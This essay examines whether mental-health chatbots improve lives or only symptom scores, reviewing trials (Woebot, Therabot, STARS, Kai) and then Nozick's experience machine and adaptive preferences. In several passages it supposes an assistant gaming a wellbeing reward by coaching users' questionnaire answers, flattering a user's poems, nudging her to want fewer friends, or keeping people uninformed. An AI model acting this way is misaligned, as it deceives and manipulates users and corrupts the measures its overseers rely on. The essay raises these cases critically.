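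The PHQ-9 already covers some daily functioning. Four of its items concern low mood, loss of interest, feeling like a failure, and thoughts of death or self-harm. The other five ask about sleep, energy, appetite, concentration, and moving unusually slowly or restlessly. If Dana's score falls by four points, she may be sleeping through the night and able to finish a book again, or she may still sleep as badly but no longer feel like a failure. Researchers could distinguish these cases by publishing scores for each item, but they usually report only totals.

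Functional scales measure how symptoms affect a person's daily life. Patients in the trial *Transdiagnostic Cognitive Control Training for Patients Waiting for Outpatient Psychotherapy* filled in the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, one of the best known. It has five items on how badly a problem impairs someone's work and social life, each rated from 0 to 8. The World Health Organization's WHODAS 2.0 measures how much difficulty people have had over the past 30 days with activities such as household tasks, concentrating and keeping up a friendship.

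Scales of daily functioning are self-reports too. To fill in the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, people have to judge how much their problem contributed to a bad week at work, and someone in a better mood may blame it less. The short form of WHODAS even includes a question about how much health problems have affected the person emotionally. Attendance and sick-leave records don't depend on these judgments, but a person may also return to work because their sick pay has run out.

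### From Woebot to Therabot

In 2017 Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile published the first randomised trial of a mental-health chatbot. Their chatbot, Woebot, followed scripts based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question gloomy thoughts and resume activities they have dropped. Seventy students either used Woebot for two weeks or received an e-book about depression. According to *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being*, the Woebot group's average score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, fell from 14.3 to 11.1, while the control group's didn't change significantly. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* puts the difference in depression between the groups at about 0.44 standard deviations and reports no significant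 difference in anxiety. Because the trial ended after two weeks, it couldn't show whether the improvement lasted.

Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, writes its own replies. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested it on 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people the app and prompted them daily for four weeks to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. On average, users sent 260 messages and spent about six hours on the app. Staff reviewed the chatbot's replies after it had sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

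National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 points after eight. Researchers usually count a fall of five points as meaningful to a patient. The Therabot group's scores fell by more than that, but only the difference between the groups, about 3.5 points, can be credited to the chatbot. Compared with the waiting-list group, anxiety fell by 0.84 standard deviations more at four weeks and 0.79 more at eight, and concerns about weight fell by 0.82 and 0.63 more.

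These are large effects for an app, but Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) overstates them. It reports a 51% reduction in symptoms among people with depression and gains in "overall well-being". The 51% is the change among Therabot users alone, so it includes any improvement they would have made without the chatbot. The trial's registration, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, lists three symptom questionnaires and a satisfaction survey, but no wellbeing scale and no separate measure of work, study or social life.

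The eight-week result is also weaker evidence of lasting improvement than it seems, because people could keep using Therabot until then. Dana's assistant had the same advantage when it comforted her shortly before a late survey. To find out which improvements last without the chatbot, researchers would have to end access some time before measuring them.

### Depression scores and wellbeing scores

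Recent meta-analyses, which pool several trials, find a smaller effect on depression than the Therabot trial's headline figures suggest. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. Chatbot users ended with depression scores 0.40 standard deviations lower than the control group's, which means a randomly chosen user would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen control participant about 61% of the time. For anxiety, the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

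Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, looked only at university students. They found nearly the same effect on depression, 0.41, when the control group got a waiting list or something equally undemanding, but also an effect of 0.44 on anxiety. Each estimate is based on three or four comparisons. Other reviews also disagree about anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026) found that the reviews draw heavily on the same trials, so their agreement about depression is weaker evidence than the number of reviews suggests.

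Chatbots have had less effect on measures of wellbeing than on symptoms. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* summarises an earlier meta-analysis in which chatbots reduced depression and distress but had no significant effect on overall psychological wellbeing. *Effectiveness of Conversational Agents on Patient-Reported Outcomes in Chronic Pain Management* (2026) also found improvements in depression, anxiety, stress and pain scores among people with chronic pain, but the effect on wellbeing was 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.63.

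This pattern seems to count against the idea that chatbots simply make people content. A friendly app that put users in a generous mood should raise their scores on "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" at least as much as it lowers their scores for appetite problems. The evidence is only suggestive, because the wide confidence intervals leave room for a moderate effect on wellbeing.

### Trials that measured more than symptoms

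Four trials published in 2026 put measures of functioning, quality of life or wellbeing next to symptom scales.

*A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* (Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) tested STARS, a World Health Organization chatbot, with 344 distressed young people in Jordan. STARS follows a decision tree and doesn't use AI. The STARS group worked through ten sessions and received five weekly support calls from a person, while the control group received enhanced usual care.

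In a three-week study, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. None of the 147 participants was in psychiatric treatment. Besides the PHQ-9, the researchers used the ODSIS, a five-question scale of how severe a person's depression is and how much it interferes with their life, and the WHO-5, which asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives.

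For *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbot Wysa to patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service (NHS). They measured quality of life with the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression.

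The largest of the four studies was *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026). It assigned 977 distressed students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for twelve weeks, and followed up three months later.

In the table, the numbers are differences from the control group in standard deviations, where the trial reported them.

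| Trial | Symptoms | Functioning, quality of life or wellbeing | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARS with phone calls, at 3 months (Bryant and colleagues) | Anxiety (0.70) and depression (0.61) improved | Functional impairment and wellbeing improved | Yes, both improved |
| ChatMind, at 3 weeks (Kuta and colleagues) | Depression improved (0.47), anxiety not significantly (0.37) | ODSIS (0.25) and WHO-5 (0.12) not significantly better | No |
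| ChatGPT, at 3 weeks (Kuta and colleagues) | Depression improved (0.44), anxiety not significantly (0.27) | ODSIS (0.12) and WHO-5 (0.20) not significantly better | No |
| Wysa, at 12 weeks (Meinert and colleagues) | No difference | No difference in quality of life | Yes, neither improved |
| Kai, 3 months after treatment (Shoshani and colleagues) | Anxiety and depression improved, post-traumatic stress did not | WHO-5 and life satisfaction improved; functioning not among the main outcomes | Mostly, but only for felt contentment |

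It is tempting to read the ChatMind and ChatGPT rows as proof that people's answers improved while their lives stayed the same. The trial was too small to show that. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a simple comparison needs roughly

people per group = 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.25, the size observed for ChatMind on the ODSIS, would require about 256 people per group, but the ChatMind group had 44 and the control group had 43. Every estimate was in the direction of improvement. The participants were volunteers from the general public, so they may also have had little impairment to reduce.

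The Wysa trial was even smaller. Meinert and colleagues planned for 480 patients but recruited 76 and analysed 46, all of whom could also have standard NHS therapy. Their report includes one objective measure of people's lives, whether they had a job. Five people in each group were employed when the NHS first assessed them, and three in each group were employed according to later records. These are too few to show whether Wysa had an effect, but they do show that a health service can collect employment data during routine care.

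STARS provides the best evidence that chatbots can improve functioning, but the phone calls may account for much of the improvement, and the functional result is also self-reported. An earlier feasibility trial, *Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan*, measured functioning with WHODAS through an online questionnaire and gave the control group a web page of basic information. A young person phoned every week might well report fewer difficulties out of courtesy, but might equally have started going out again because the caller kept asking about it.

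The Kai trial is the most relevant to a developer who wants to reward wellbeing, because it used a life-satisfaction scale and found a difference three months after treatment ended. However, by the end of treatment, life satisfaction had risen by 1.0 points among students using Kai and fallen by 1.5 among those on the waiting list, so more than half of the gap came from the control group getting worse. About a third of the students dropped out before the follow-up.

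### Why answers might improve on their own

People who use a therapy chatbot know they are using one and expect it to help. Psychologists call a change produced by this expectation an expectancy effect. Drug trials control for it with a placebo, but researchers can't hide from patients whether they are talking to a chatbot. Dartmouth Health registered the Therabot trial as single-blind, which usually means that either the patients or the staff don't know who is in which group. The patients plainly knew which group they were in, and they filled in the questionnaires themselves.

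A waiting list makes this worse because people on it know they are missing out, and they may put off looking for help elsewhere because they expect to get the app soon. Exams or the war seem more likely than disappointment to explain why Kai's control group declined, since the students in group therapy weren't waiting for anything and their anxiety rose by almost exactly as much, from 7.5 to 8.7 points. If so, Kai may have protected its users from a real deterioration.

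When trials compare one chatbot with another, participants' expectations differ much less, and the advantage of therapy chatbots largely disappears. Shao and colleagues found two trials that compared MYLO, a chatbot for working through problems, with a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. The ELIZA users ended slightly better off, but the confidence intervals are so wide that either program could be much better than the other. ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT on any scale, even though only the ChatMind group had structured therapy.

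If two chatbots produce similar symptom reports, any attentive chatbot may elicit grateful answers without helping, or any attentive chatbot may really help, because people benefit from putting a problem into words. Therapists have argued for decades over how much of their success comes from specific techniques and how much from a good relationship. Comparing chatbots can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict no difference.

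Gratitude is hard to separate from benefit for the same reason. Shoshani and colleagues' main report on the Kai trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, found a strong association between improvement and students' sense of alliance with the chatbot, meaning a sense of working together towards shared goals (β = −0.58). A good alliance may help people recover, but people who are recovering anyway are also likely to think well of whatever they were using, and some students may have reported improvement because they liked the chatbot.

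Users also get practice at describing themselves. In CBT, people learn to catch a thought like "I'm a failure" and replace it with something fairer, and the PHQ-9 includes a question about how often they have felt like a failure. For someone with depression that thought is part of the illness, so losing it is a real improvement. But a chatbot could also shift the answer to this question most easily, by having users rehearse new wording. Wysa administers the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 inside the app and sends the scores to the patient's health record. If a developer used those scores as rewards, the same app would coach users in how to describe themselves and administer the questionnaires that determined the assistant's reward.

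Some results are evidence against a general shift towards favourable answers. In the Kai trial, symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell no more with the chatbot than on the waiting list. If students were giving favourable answers just to be nice about Kai, they would be expected to report fewer nightmares and flashbacks too. However, their scores on that scale were close to normal at the start, so there was little room for a difference. Treatment can also shift scores in the unfavourable direction, as in the trial of psychotherapy and antidepressants.

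### Relief first, functioning later

A clinician might object that this expects too much of the questionnaires, because a person with depression who no longer dreads waking up is better off whether or not they have found a job. On this view, the Therabot trial can count as a success without attendance records. That seems right if symptoms fall because of a real change in how someone feels. The worry should be confined to answers that change when the feeling doesn't, and to relief that takes the place of something the person needed more.

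The clinician can add that relief often comes before better functioning. In 1993 the psychologist Kenneth Howard and colleagues proposed that patients in psychotherapy improve in a typical order: they become more hopeful, then their symptoms ease, and only later do they function better at work and with other people. If chatbots work this way, a four-week trial would show symptom relief, as these trials have, but a functional scale would show little change until months later. But the order isn't fixed. Behavioural activation, a part of CBT that Woebot also used, has people resume activities while they still feel bad, on the theory that this will improve their mood.

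Chatbot trials provide little evidence about whether symptoms or daily functioning improve first. In a trial described in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (2025), users' depression scores had fallen by one point after ten days but were back at their starting level at one month. A meta-analysis of 32 trials with 6,089 participants, summarised in *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support*, found that short-term effects didn't consistently last. If relief fades within a month, a person has little time to rebuild a working life. In the STARS trial, symptoms and functioning had both improved at three months, which fits the clinician's account but doesn't show which improved first.

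The order matters to a developer because a PHQ-9 score taken two weeks after a conversation would earn the same reward whether the relief was the start of a recovery or about to wear off. Rewarding relief early would do little harm if relief reliably led to better functioning, but no chatbot trial has yet established that it does.

### A trial that could tell the explanations apart

Heinz and colleagues' trial shows the need for a more demanding comparison, and the Dartmouth centre that developed Therabot calls for one in its summary of the trial.

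One group would use the therapy chatbot, a second would use an equally friendly chatbot with no therapeutic method, and a third would wait. The researchers would tell both chatbot groups the same thing about what to expect, and ask them beforehand how much they thought their chatbot would help. A difference in results between the two chatbot groups would suggest that the method had an effect, while a difference between the friendly-chatbot group and the waiting group would suggest an effect of attention, expectation or gratitude.

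A chatbot trial would need participants who have room to improve. *Effects of a self-guided digital mental health self-help intervention for Syrian refugees* describes a trial in Egypt that admitted only people who were both distressed and functioning poorly, and made distress and functioning (WHODAS) scores its joint main outcomes. Both improved slightly. The program was a self-help course, not a chatbot, but chatbot researchers could copy the trial's design.

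To test the order of recovery, researchers would measure symptoms and functioning every few weeks and withdraw the chatbot well before the last measurement. They would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's own judgement. Interviewers who don't know which chatbot each person used could rate symptoms, a flatmate could report whether the person gets up in the morning, and a university could supply attendance and exam results with the person's consent. By the rule above, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people per group, or 1,200 in all. The Kai trial had 977 participants, who were at an age when many people's attendance and marks are already recorded.

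Even these records would need careful reading. If reported symptoms fell but attendance didn't change, the students might have learned to report fewer symptoms without getting better, or they might have attended every lecture while depressed and now find it easier to go. The interviewers' ratings would help distinguish these cases, because interviewers can ask a student what getting to a nine o'clock lecture is like.

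## The experience machine

Suppose an ideal trial showed that a chatbot made its users feel better without changing the rest of their lives. Whether those users were now better off would depend on what makes a life good for the person living it, which we couldn't learn from attendance records. Hedonists would count the users as better off because they felt better. The best-known objection to hedonism is a thought experiment called the experience machine.

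### Two versions of the machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. While plugged in, you would think it was all really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

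Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and he gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Nozick therefore called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine limits people to a world other people made, with no contact with any deeper reality.

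Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine would make you as brave or witty as you liked, and a result machine would produce any effect on the world that you would have produced yourself. He still found them disturbing, because they would live people's lives for them.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the choice to enter the machine permanent and added an example without a machine. An artist takes pride in his work, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it. His partner is secretly unfaithful and his children detest him. He never finds out, and he enjoys his life. Few parents would want this for their child. According to Nozick, the artist wants people to admire his work, not just to believe that they do, and he is pleased because he thinks they admire it.

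### From refusing to being worse off

The thought experiment asks what people would choose, but hedonism is a claim about what is good for them. Getting from one to the other takes several steps:

1. A person's experiences would be better on the machine than in ordinary life.
2. Most people would refuse it anyway, even if it worked perfectly and nobody else needed them.
3. The best explanation is that they care about living in contact with reality for its own sake.
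4. The best explanation of why so many people care about this is that it is good for them.
5. Wellbeing therefore doesn't consist of experiences alone.

Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) accepts that people care about more than their experiences, but rejects the inference from what they care about to what is good for them. He attributes the mistake to an ambiguity in the word "matters". Something can matter to a person in the sense that they care about it, as when they hope it won't rain today. It can also matter in the sense that it makes a life go well, which is what someone may mean by saying that philosophy is all that matters in life. People who refuse to enter Nozick's machine show that reality matters to them in the first sense, but his conclusion requires the second.

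The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* makes a similar point about money. Most people value money, but that doesn't mean those who don't are mistaken. The article therefore treats the experience machine argument as an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation of why people refuse to plug in would defeat it.

Nozick didn't want to rest his case on desire. He wrote that contact with reality is "important whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important. That may be true, but hedonists deny it, so people's refusals to plug into the machine have to support it.

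Even if the argument works, it shows only that life on the machine lacks something good. Enough pleasure might still make up for the loss.

### What people choose

Nozick didn't test his prediction. The Chronicle of Higher Education described a reversed version of the thought experiment that Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, ran in 2010. In it, a stranger tells you that your whole life has been a computer program and offers to unplug you. De Brigard told one group of students nothing about their real lives, a second group that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

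Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine, and he now has to choose between the machine and reality for good. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

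Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of the machine with an "experience pill", which changes how good a person feels without putting them in a simulated world. They also offered a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, gave American adults a cleaned-up version of the original choice. In a variant, their family and friends had already moved into machines.

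| Choice | Experimenters | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine, 1974 version | Weijers | 16% |
| Enter the machine, short version | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| Enter the machine, cleaned-up version | Weijers | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends already in machines | Weijers | 68% |
| Stay in the machine, real life unknown | De Brigard | 46% |
| Stay in the machine, real life in prison | De Brigard | 87% |
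| Stay in the machine, real life rich in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Machine for Boris, who will be much happier there | Weijers | 55% |
| Machine for Boris, who will be equally happy either way | Rowland | 10% |
| Take the experience pill | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
| Take the functioning pill | Hindriks and Douven | 89% |

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If people refused the machine because they valued reality, most of those already inside should have wanted to leave, yet half of those told they were really rich and living in Monaco chose to stay. But each group had only about 24 students, so this result differed by just one person from that of the group told nothing about their real lives. The prison result is also a poor test, since anyone who cares about pleasure at all has a reason to avoid prison.

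Weijers's experiments suggest that status quo bias is only part of the explanation. Responses to the original machine and to Boris's choice differ by about 40 percentage points. In his 2019 slides, Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to deciding for a stranger, and 12 to splitting Boris's past between the machine and reality. Deciding for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, so the bias could account for more than the last 12 points.

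A preference for the life one already has may not be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith replied to De Brigard that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know, and that wanting to keep them is rational. *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being* points out that most people would also turn down an extremely happy life in the real world if they could never see their family and friends again. The jump from 42% to 68% in Weijers's later study fits this, since most people no longer wanted to stay in reality once their families had gone.

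Weijers and Nicholls (2018) conclude in *Freebie Problem* that the experiments undermine the claims that the vast majority of people refuse the machine and that they do so because reality matters to them. Rowland disagrees, arguing that someone who values both pleasure and reality might still send Boris, the character in Weijers's story, into the machine because he will be far happier there. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

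The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a serious flaw that Rowland's participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. It also points out that Boris gave up nothing for reality in this version, so even someone who was 99% sure that only pleasure counts should choose reality, just in case. Rowland replies to the first criticism that participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said they would have picked a "makes no difference" option. The second criticism is harder to answer, though most participants wrote that reality matters in itself.

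In their answers about the experience machine, people seem to weigh pleasure against other things they value. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that the answers are only calculations about trade-offs, not judgements about what is valuable. But people can hardly trade pleasure against reality unless they give reality some weight. Whether they are right to give it weight remains an open question.

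The two pills most closely match the contrast between inducing contentment and improving lives. Many more people would take a pill to function better than one to feel better. A hedonist can explain this too, because people who function better can usually expect to enjoy their lives more.

### How hedonists explain the refusals

One hedonist explanation for why people refuse the machine is that they are afraid it will break down. Weijers classified about a third of those who refused the original machine as rejecting something the story had told them to assume, such as that the machine works. Although Silverstein defends hedonism, he doesn't think this fear explains enough. He suggests that most people would still refuse if they could try the machine before committing.

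Others refuse because of their duties. Guido Löhr asked philosophers about the machine in 2018, and some answered that they couldn't ignore their husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad. Readers are supposed to set such duties aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople ignored part of the story or added to it, so training in philosophy didn't seem to help. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer apply a similar explanation to pairs of lives that feel identical. A real scientist helps other people and a simulated one doesn't, so we may prefer the real life because it is morally better, even if it is no better for the scientist.

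A deeper explanation is that valuing things besides pleasure tends to bring more pleasure. Silverstein argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. People who care about their friends for their own sake tend to have better friendships, and enjoy them more, than people who treat friends as a source of fun. The machine would make it possible to be happy without real friends, but the desire for real friends would remain. The encyclopedia objects that this explanation requires people to desire pleasure unconsciously even when they consciously choose to give it up, and nobody has shown that they do. It accepts a weaker version, in which pleasure explains part of the reluctance to enter the machine.

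In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) argues that philosophers should take hedonism more seriously. *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) reconstructs his argument that evolution explains why people value accomplishment and authenticity, and that this explanation casts doubt on whether these things are really good for them. For example, an ancestor who cared whether there was really fruit on the tree would have eaten better than one who was happy to imagine it. But evolution also explains why people like pleasure, so a hedonist has to say why the explanation discredits accomplishment and authenticity but not pleasure.

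*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, by Bramble, offers a positive reason to be a hedonist. This is the "experience requirement", on which something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects their experience. On this view, friends who laugh at an artist behind his back don't harm him if his experience is never affected. Some readers will find that obviously true, and others will take it as a reason to reject the requirement.

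Given these replies, the experience machine falls well short of proving hedonism false. But the replies don't commit hedonists to welcoming an assistant that soothes Dana and leaves her lonely. If friends from the walking group would give her more pleasure over the next ten years than the assistant's comfort, a hedonist should want the assistant to help her make those friends. Hedonists and their critics disagree about Dana only if comfort would make her at least as happy over her whole life as the friendships would. The trials of general assistants give little reason to expect that.

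### Comparing the machine with a soothing assistant

The assistant can be worse than the machine on consent. Nozick's customers know what they are choosing and pick their own experiences. Dana may have opened the app for help with a spreadsheet, without knowing that its training rewarded a rise in her mood. An opt-in wellbeing mode, like the one Anderson and colleagues propose, would solve much of this consent problem. But her consent wouldn't settle whether contentment alone made her better off. Nozick thought people who freely chose the machine for life would lack something important, even if they didn't want it.

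Unlike an assistant, the machine also replaces a person's whole life. Nozick had no objection to a short visit, which might teach people something or give pleasures "quite acceptable in limited doses". Ten conversations are a limited dose. Dana can still make choices and act on them, and she loses only what she would otherwise have done with the time. That loss would be small for ten minutes on a Sunday and much larger for four hours every evening.

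Drugs that improve mood are a closer comparison. Philosophy Now's *The Experience Machine and Psychiatric Drugs* describes them as arguably a kind of experience machine, because they change how people experience their lives. But a patient who takes an antidepressant still has a real job and real friends, and may find it easier to keep both.

Dana can also stop whenever she likes. A person in the permanent machine can't, and wouldn't think to, because they don't know they are in one. But Dana might not stop. Some people in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to miss the AI more while liking it less. And if status quo bias can make people refuse a machine that would be good for them, it can also make them keep an assistant that isn't. So when a regular user says she wouldn't give up her assistant, that is weak evidence that it is good for her.

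The largest difference is that almost everything people in the machine believe about their surroundings is false. But an assistant could also deceive Dana, for instance by telling her that her clumsy poems are brilliant. She would then be in much the same position as Nozick's artist, and anyone who thinks he is badly off should think she is too.

But the assistant can cheer Dana up without deceiving her. Suppose it jokes with her about a wardrobe she has built upside down, and she goes to bed in a better mood. She knows she has no friends in the city and has been talking to software. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) gives a similar example from the virtual world Second Life, where people find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. Dana's good mood could pass part of the philosopher L. W. Sumner's test, which requires satisfaction to be informed and autonomous.

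A critic of hedonism could object that Dana's cheerfulness doesn't suit her situation. Nozick wrote that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experience pill raises this question about fitting feelings, not the question about contact with reality. People divided almost evenly over the pill, and it is hard to say how cheerful a lonely person ought to be on a Sunday night. The thought experiment therefore gives a good reason to object to an assistant that deceives Dana, but it doesn't settle whether she is better off when an honest one lifts her mood, or whether she would be better off if the assistant persuaded her, without saying anything false, to want fewer friends.

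## Adaptive preferences: contentment with less

If an assistant persuades Dana to want fewer friends without saying anything false, it hasn't deceived her, so Nozick's machine is a poor guide to her case. She is more like people who learn to be satisfied with bad conditions, a problem philosophers and economists have argued about since the early 1980s.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox to question utilitarianism in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). If a good policy is one that satisfies people's wants, the fox loses nothing when others eat all the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a strange reason to give him none.

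Elster calls preferences adaptive when people come to want something less because they can't get it, without noticing the change. Wanting it less relieves the unpleasant tension of wanting what they can't have. He contrasts this process with character planning, in which people see what is frustrating them and deliberately change what they want, as Stoics and Buddhists advise.

Someone who misses a promotion might conclude that the top job was never worth having, which is the fox's response, or he might rearrange his life to enjoy the free time his present job allows, which is character planning. According to Elster, unconscious adaptation usually lowers people's opinion of what they can't have. It also tends to go too far, so that people end up wanting less than they could get.

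Elster has no objection to preferences that change because people learn something. Suppose a farm labourer moves to a city and comes to prefer it. If his preference changed because he learned what both lives are like, he should still prefer the city after moving back to the farm. If he only got used to his surroundings, his preference will switch back.

Elster tentatively adds a formal test. When someone's options change, there should be no pair x and y such that

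the person preferred x to y before, and prefers y to x afterwards

The fox may lose interest in grapes, but if he used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, that loss shouldn't reverse his preference. Dana would pass this test if she once preferred a Saturday with friends to a Saturday alone and now doesn't mind which she has. She would fail if she now preferred to be alone, even if she had tried solitude and found that she loved it, so we still have to ask how the change came about.

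Better prospects can also make people less satisfied. A study of American soldiers published in 1949 found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The soldiers may have expected too much, but Elster suggests they may instead have let themselves want a promotion once it became a real prospect. He thinks such frustration can be worth having, and rejects solving social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers". A wellbeing reward could discourage an assistant from causing even worthwhile frustration. If the assistant showed Dana that she could reasonably hope for a better job, her rating might fall for months.

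### Satisfied and deprived

The economist Amartya Sen described a harder case in *The Standard of Living* (1985): someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen agrees that this person's happiness is worth something, but denies that it gives them a high standard of living. He doesn't think it helps to ask whether people get what they want, because some have only "the courage to desire little".

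In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen explains why such contentment makes sense to people who expect nothing to change. They can avoid disappointment by enjoying small mercies and wanting no more than seems possible. He was writing partly about women in traditional Indian families, whose concern for the family as a whole helped sustain unequal shares of food and medical care.

The argument against relying on satisfaction measures goes roughly like this:

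1. People in bad conditions sometimes come to want or expect less because they see no prospect of anything better.
2. They then report more satisfaction, although their conditions are the same.
3. A satisfaction score doesn't distinguish them from people whose conditions have improved.
4. Someone who is hungry, ill or exploited isn't doing well just because they are satisfied.
5. Satisfaction scores therefore can't be the only measure of how well people are doing.

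This still allows satisfaction to be one measure among several. Hedonists would reject the fourth premise if the person really is happy, though they could add that hunger and illness rarely make people happy.

The first premise is easy to exaggerate. In 2008, the economist Angus Deaton analysed Gallup surveys from more than a hundred countries and found that people in poor countries rated their lives much lower on average than people in rich ones. People evidently adapt to poverty only in part.

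Reports of illness can be more misleading. In a *BMJ* editorial (2002), Sen notes that people in Kerala lived to about 74, among the longest lives in India, yet reported more illness than people in any other Indian state. Bihar, where medical care was much worse and lives were shorter, was among the states reporting the least. Americans reported even more than Keralans. Sen attributes this to schools and clinics, which teach people to recognise treatable illnesses that others take for a natural part of life. An assistant rewarded for reducing reported symptoms in Bihar could therefore get more reward by leaving people uninformed.

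Researchers have since checked some of these reports against medical tests. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) found that people's answers substantially understated how common hypertension and lung disease were. Part of the gap is due to a lack of diagnosis, since high blood pressure often has no symptoms. Ratings of overall health are more informative. In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) note that these ratings predict mortality, although people's expectations also affect them.

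Sen would look instead at people's functionings (what they manage to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life) and their capabilities (the functionings they are able to achieve). Income is no substitute for either, since a man with a parasitic disease may buy more food than his poorer neighbour and still be worse nourished.

In a 2000 book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defended a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. She argued that governments should secure a minimum level of each for everyone. The list concerns what people are able to do, so someone who chooses to fast still has a capability that a starving person lacks.

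Nussbaum gives the example of malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it. Afterwards they were much more discontented and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme would count as harmful if it were judged only by their satisfaction.

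### When it makes sense to want less

Someone still has to decide which conditions are bad enough to justify overriding a person's own judgment. The book version of Elster's essay, *Sour grapes* (reissued 2016), opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which he ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational. Most adults who once hoped to play professional football have stopped wanting to, largely because they weren't good enough, and they would gain nothing by still wanting it. Bruckner argues that whether a preference is worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal of it. If Dana thinks about why she wants fewer friends and stands by the preference, she has good reason to act on it.

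But her appraisal could have adapted as well. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife raised to want to be obedient. She would rather not wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for it. If asked to appraise her own wishes, she would endorse the wish to be obedient. L. W. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be autonomous is one attempt to deal with such cases.

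Outsiders can also be too quick to dismiss contentment. Albrecht notes in *Subjective health assessment* that some people with serious medical problems are satisfied with their quality of life, while others who seem healthy feel unwell and lonely. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, just over half of the interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent.

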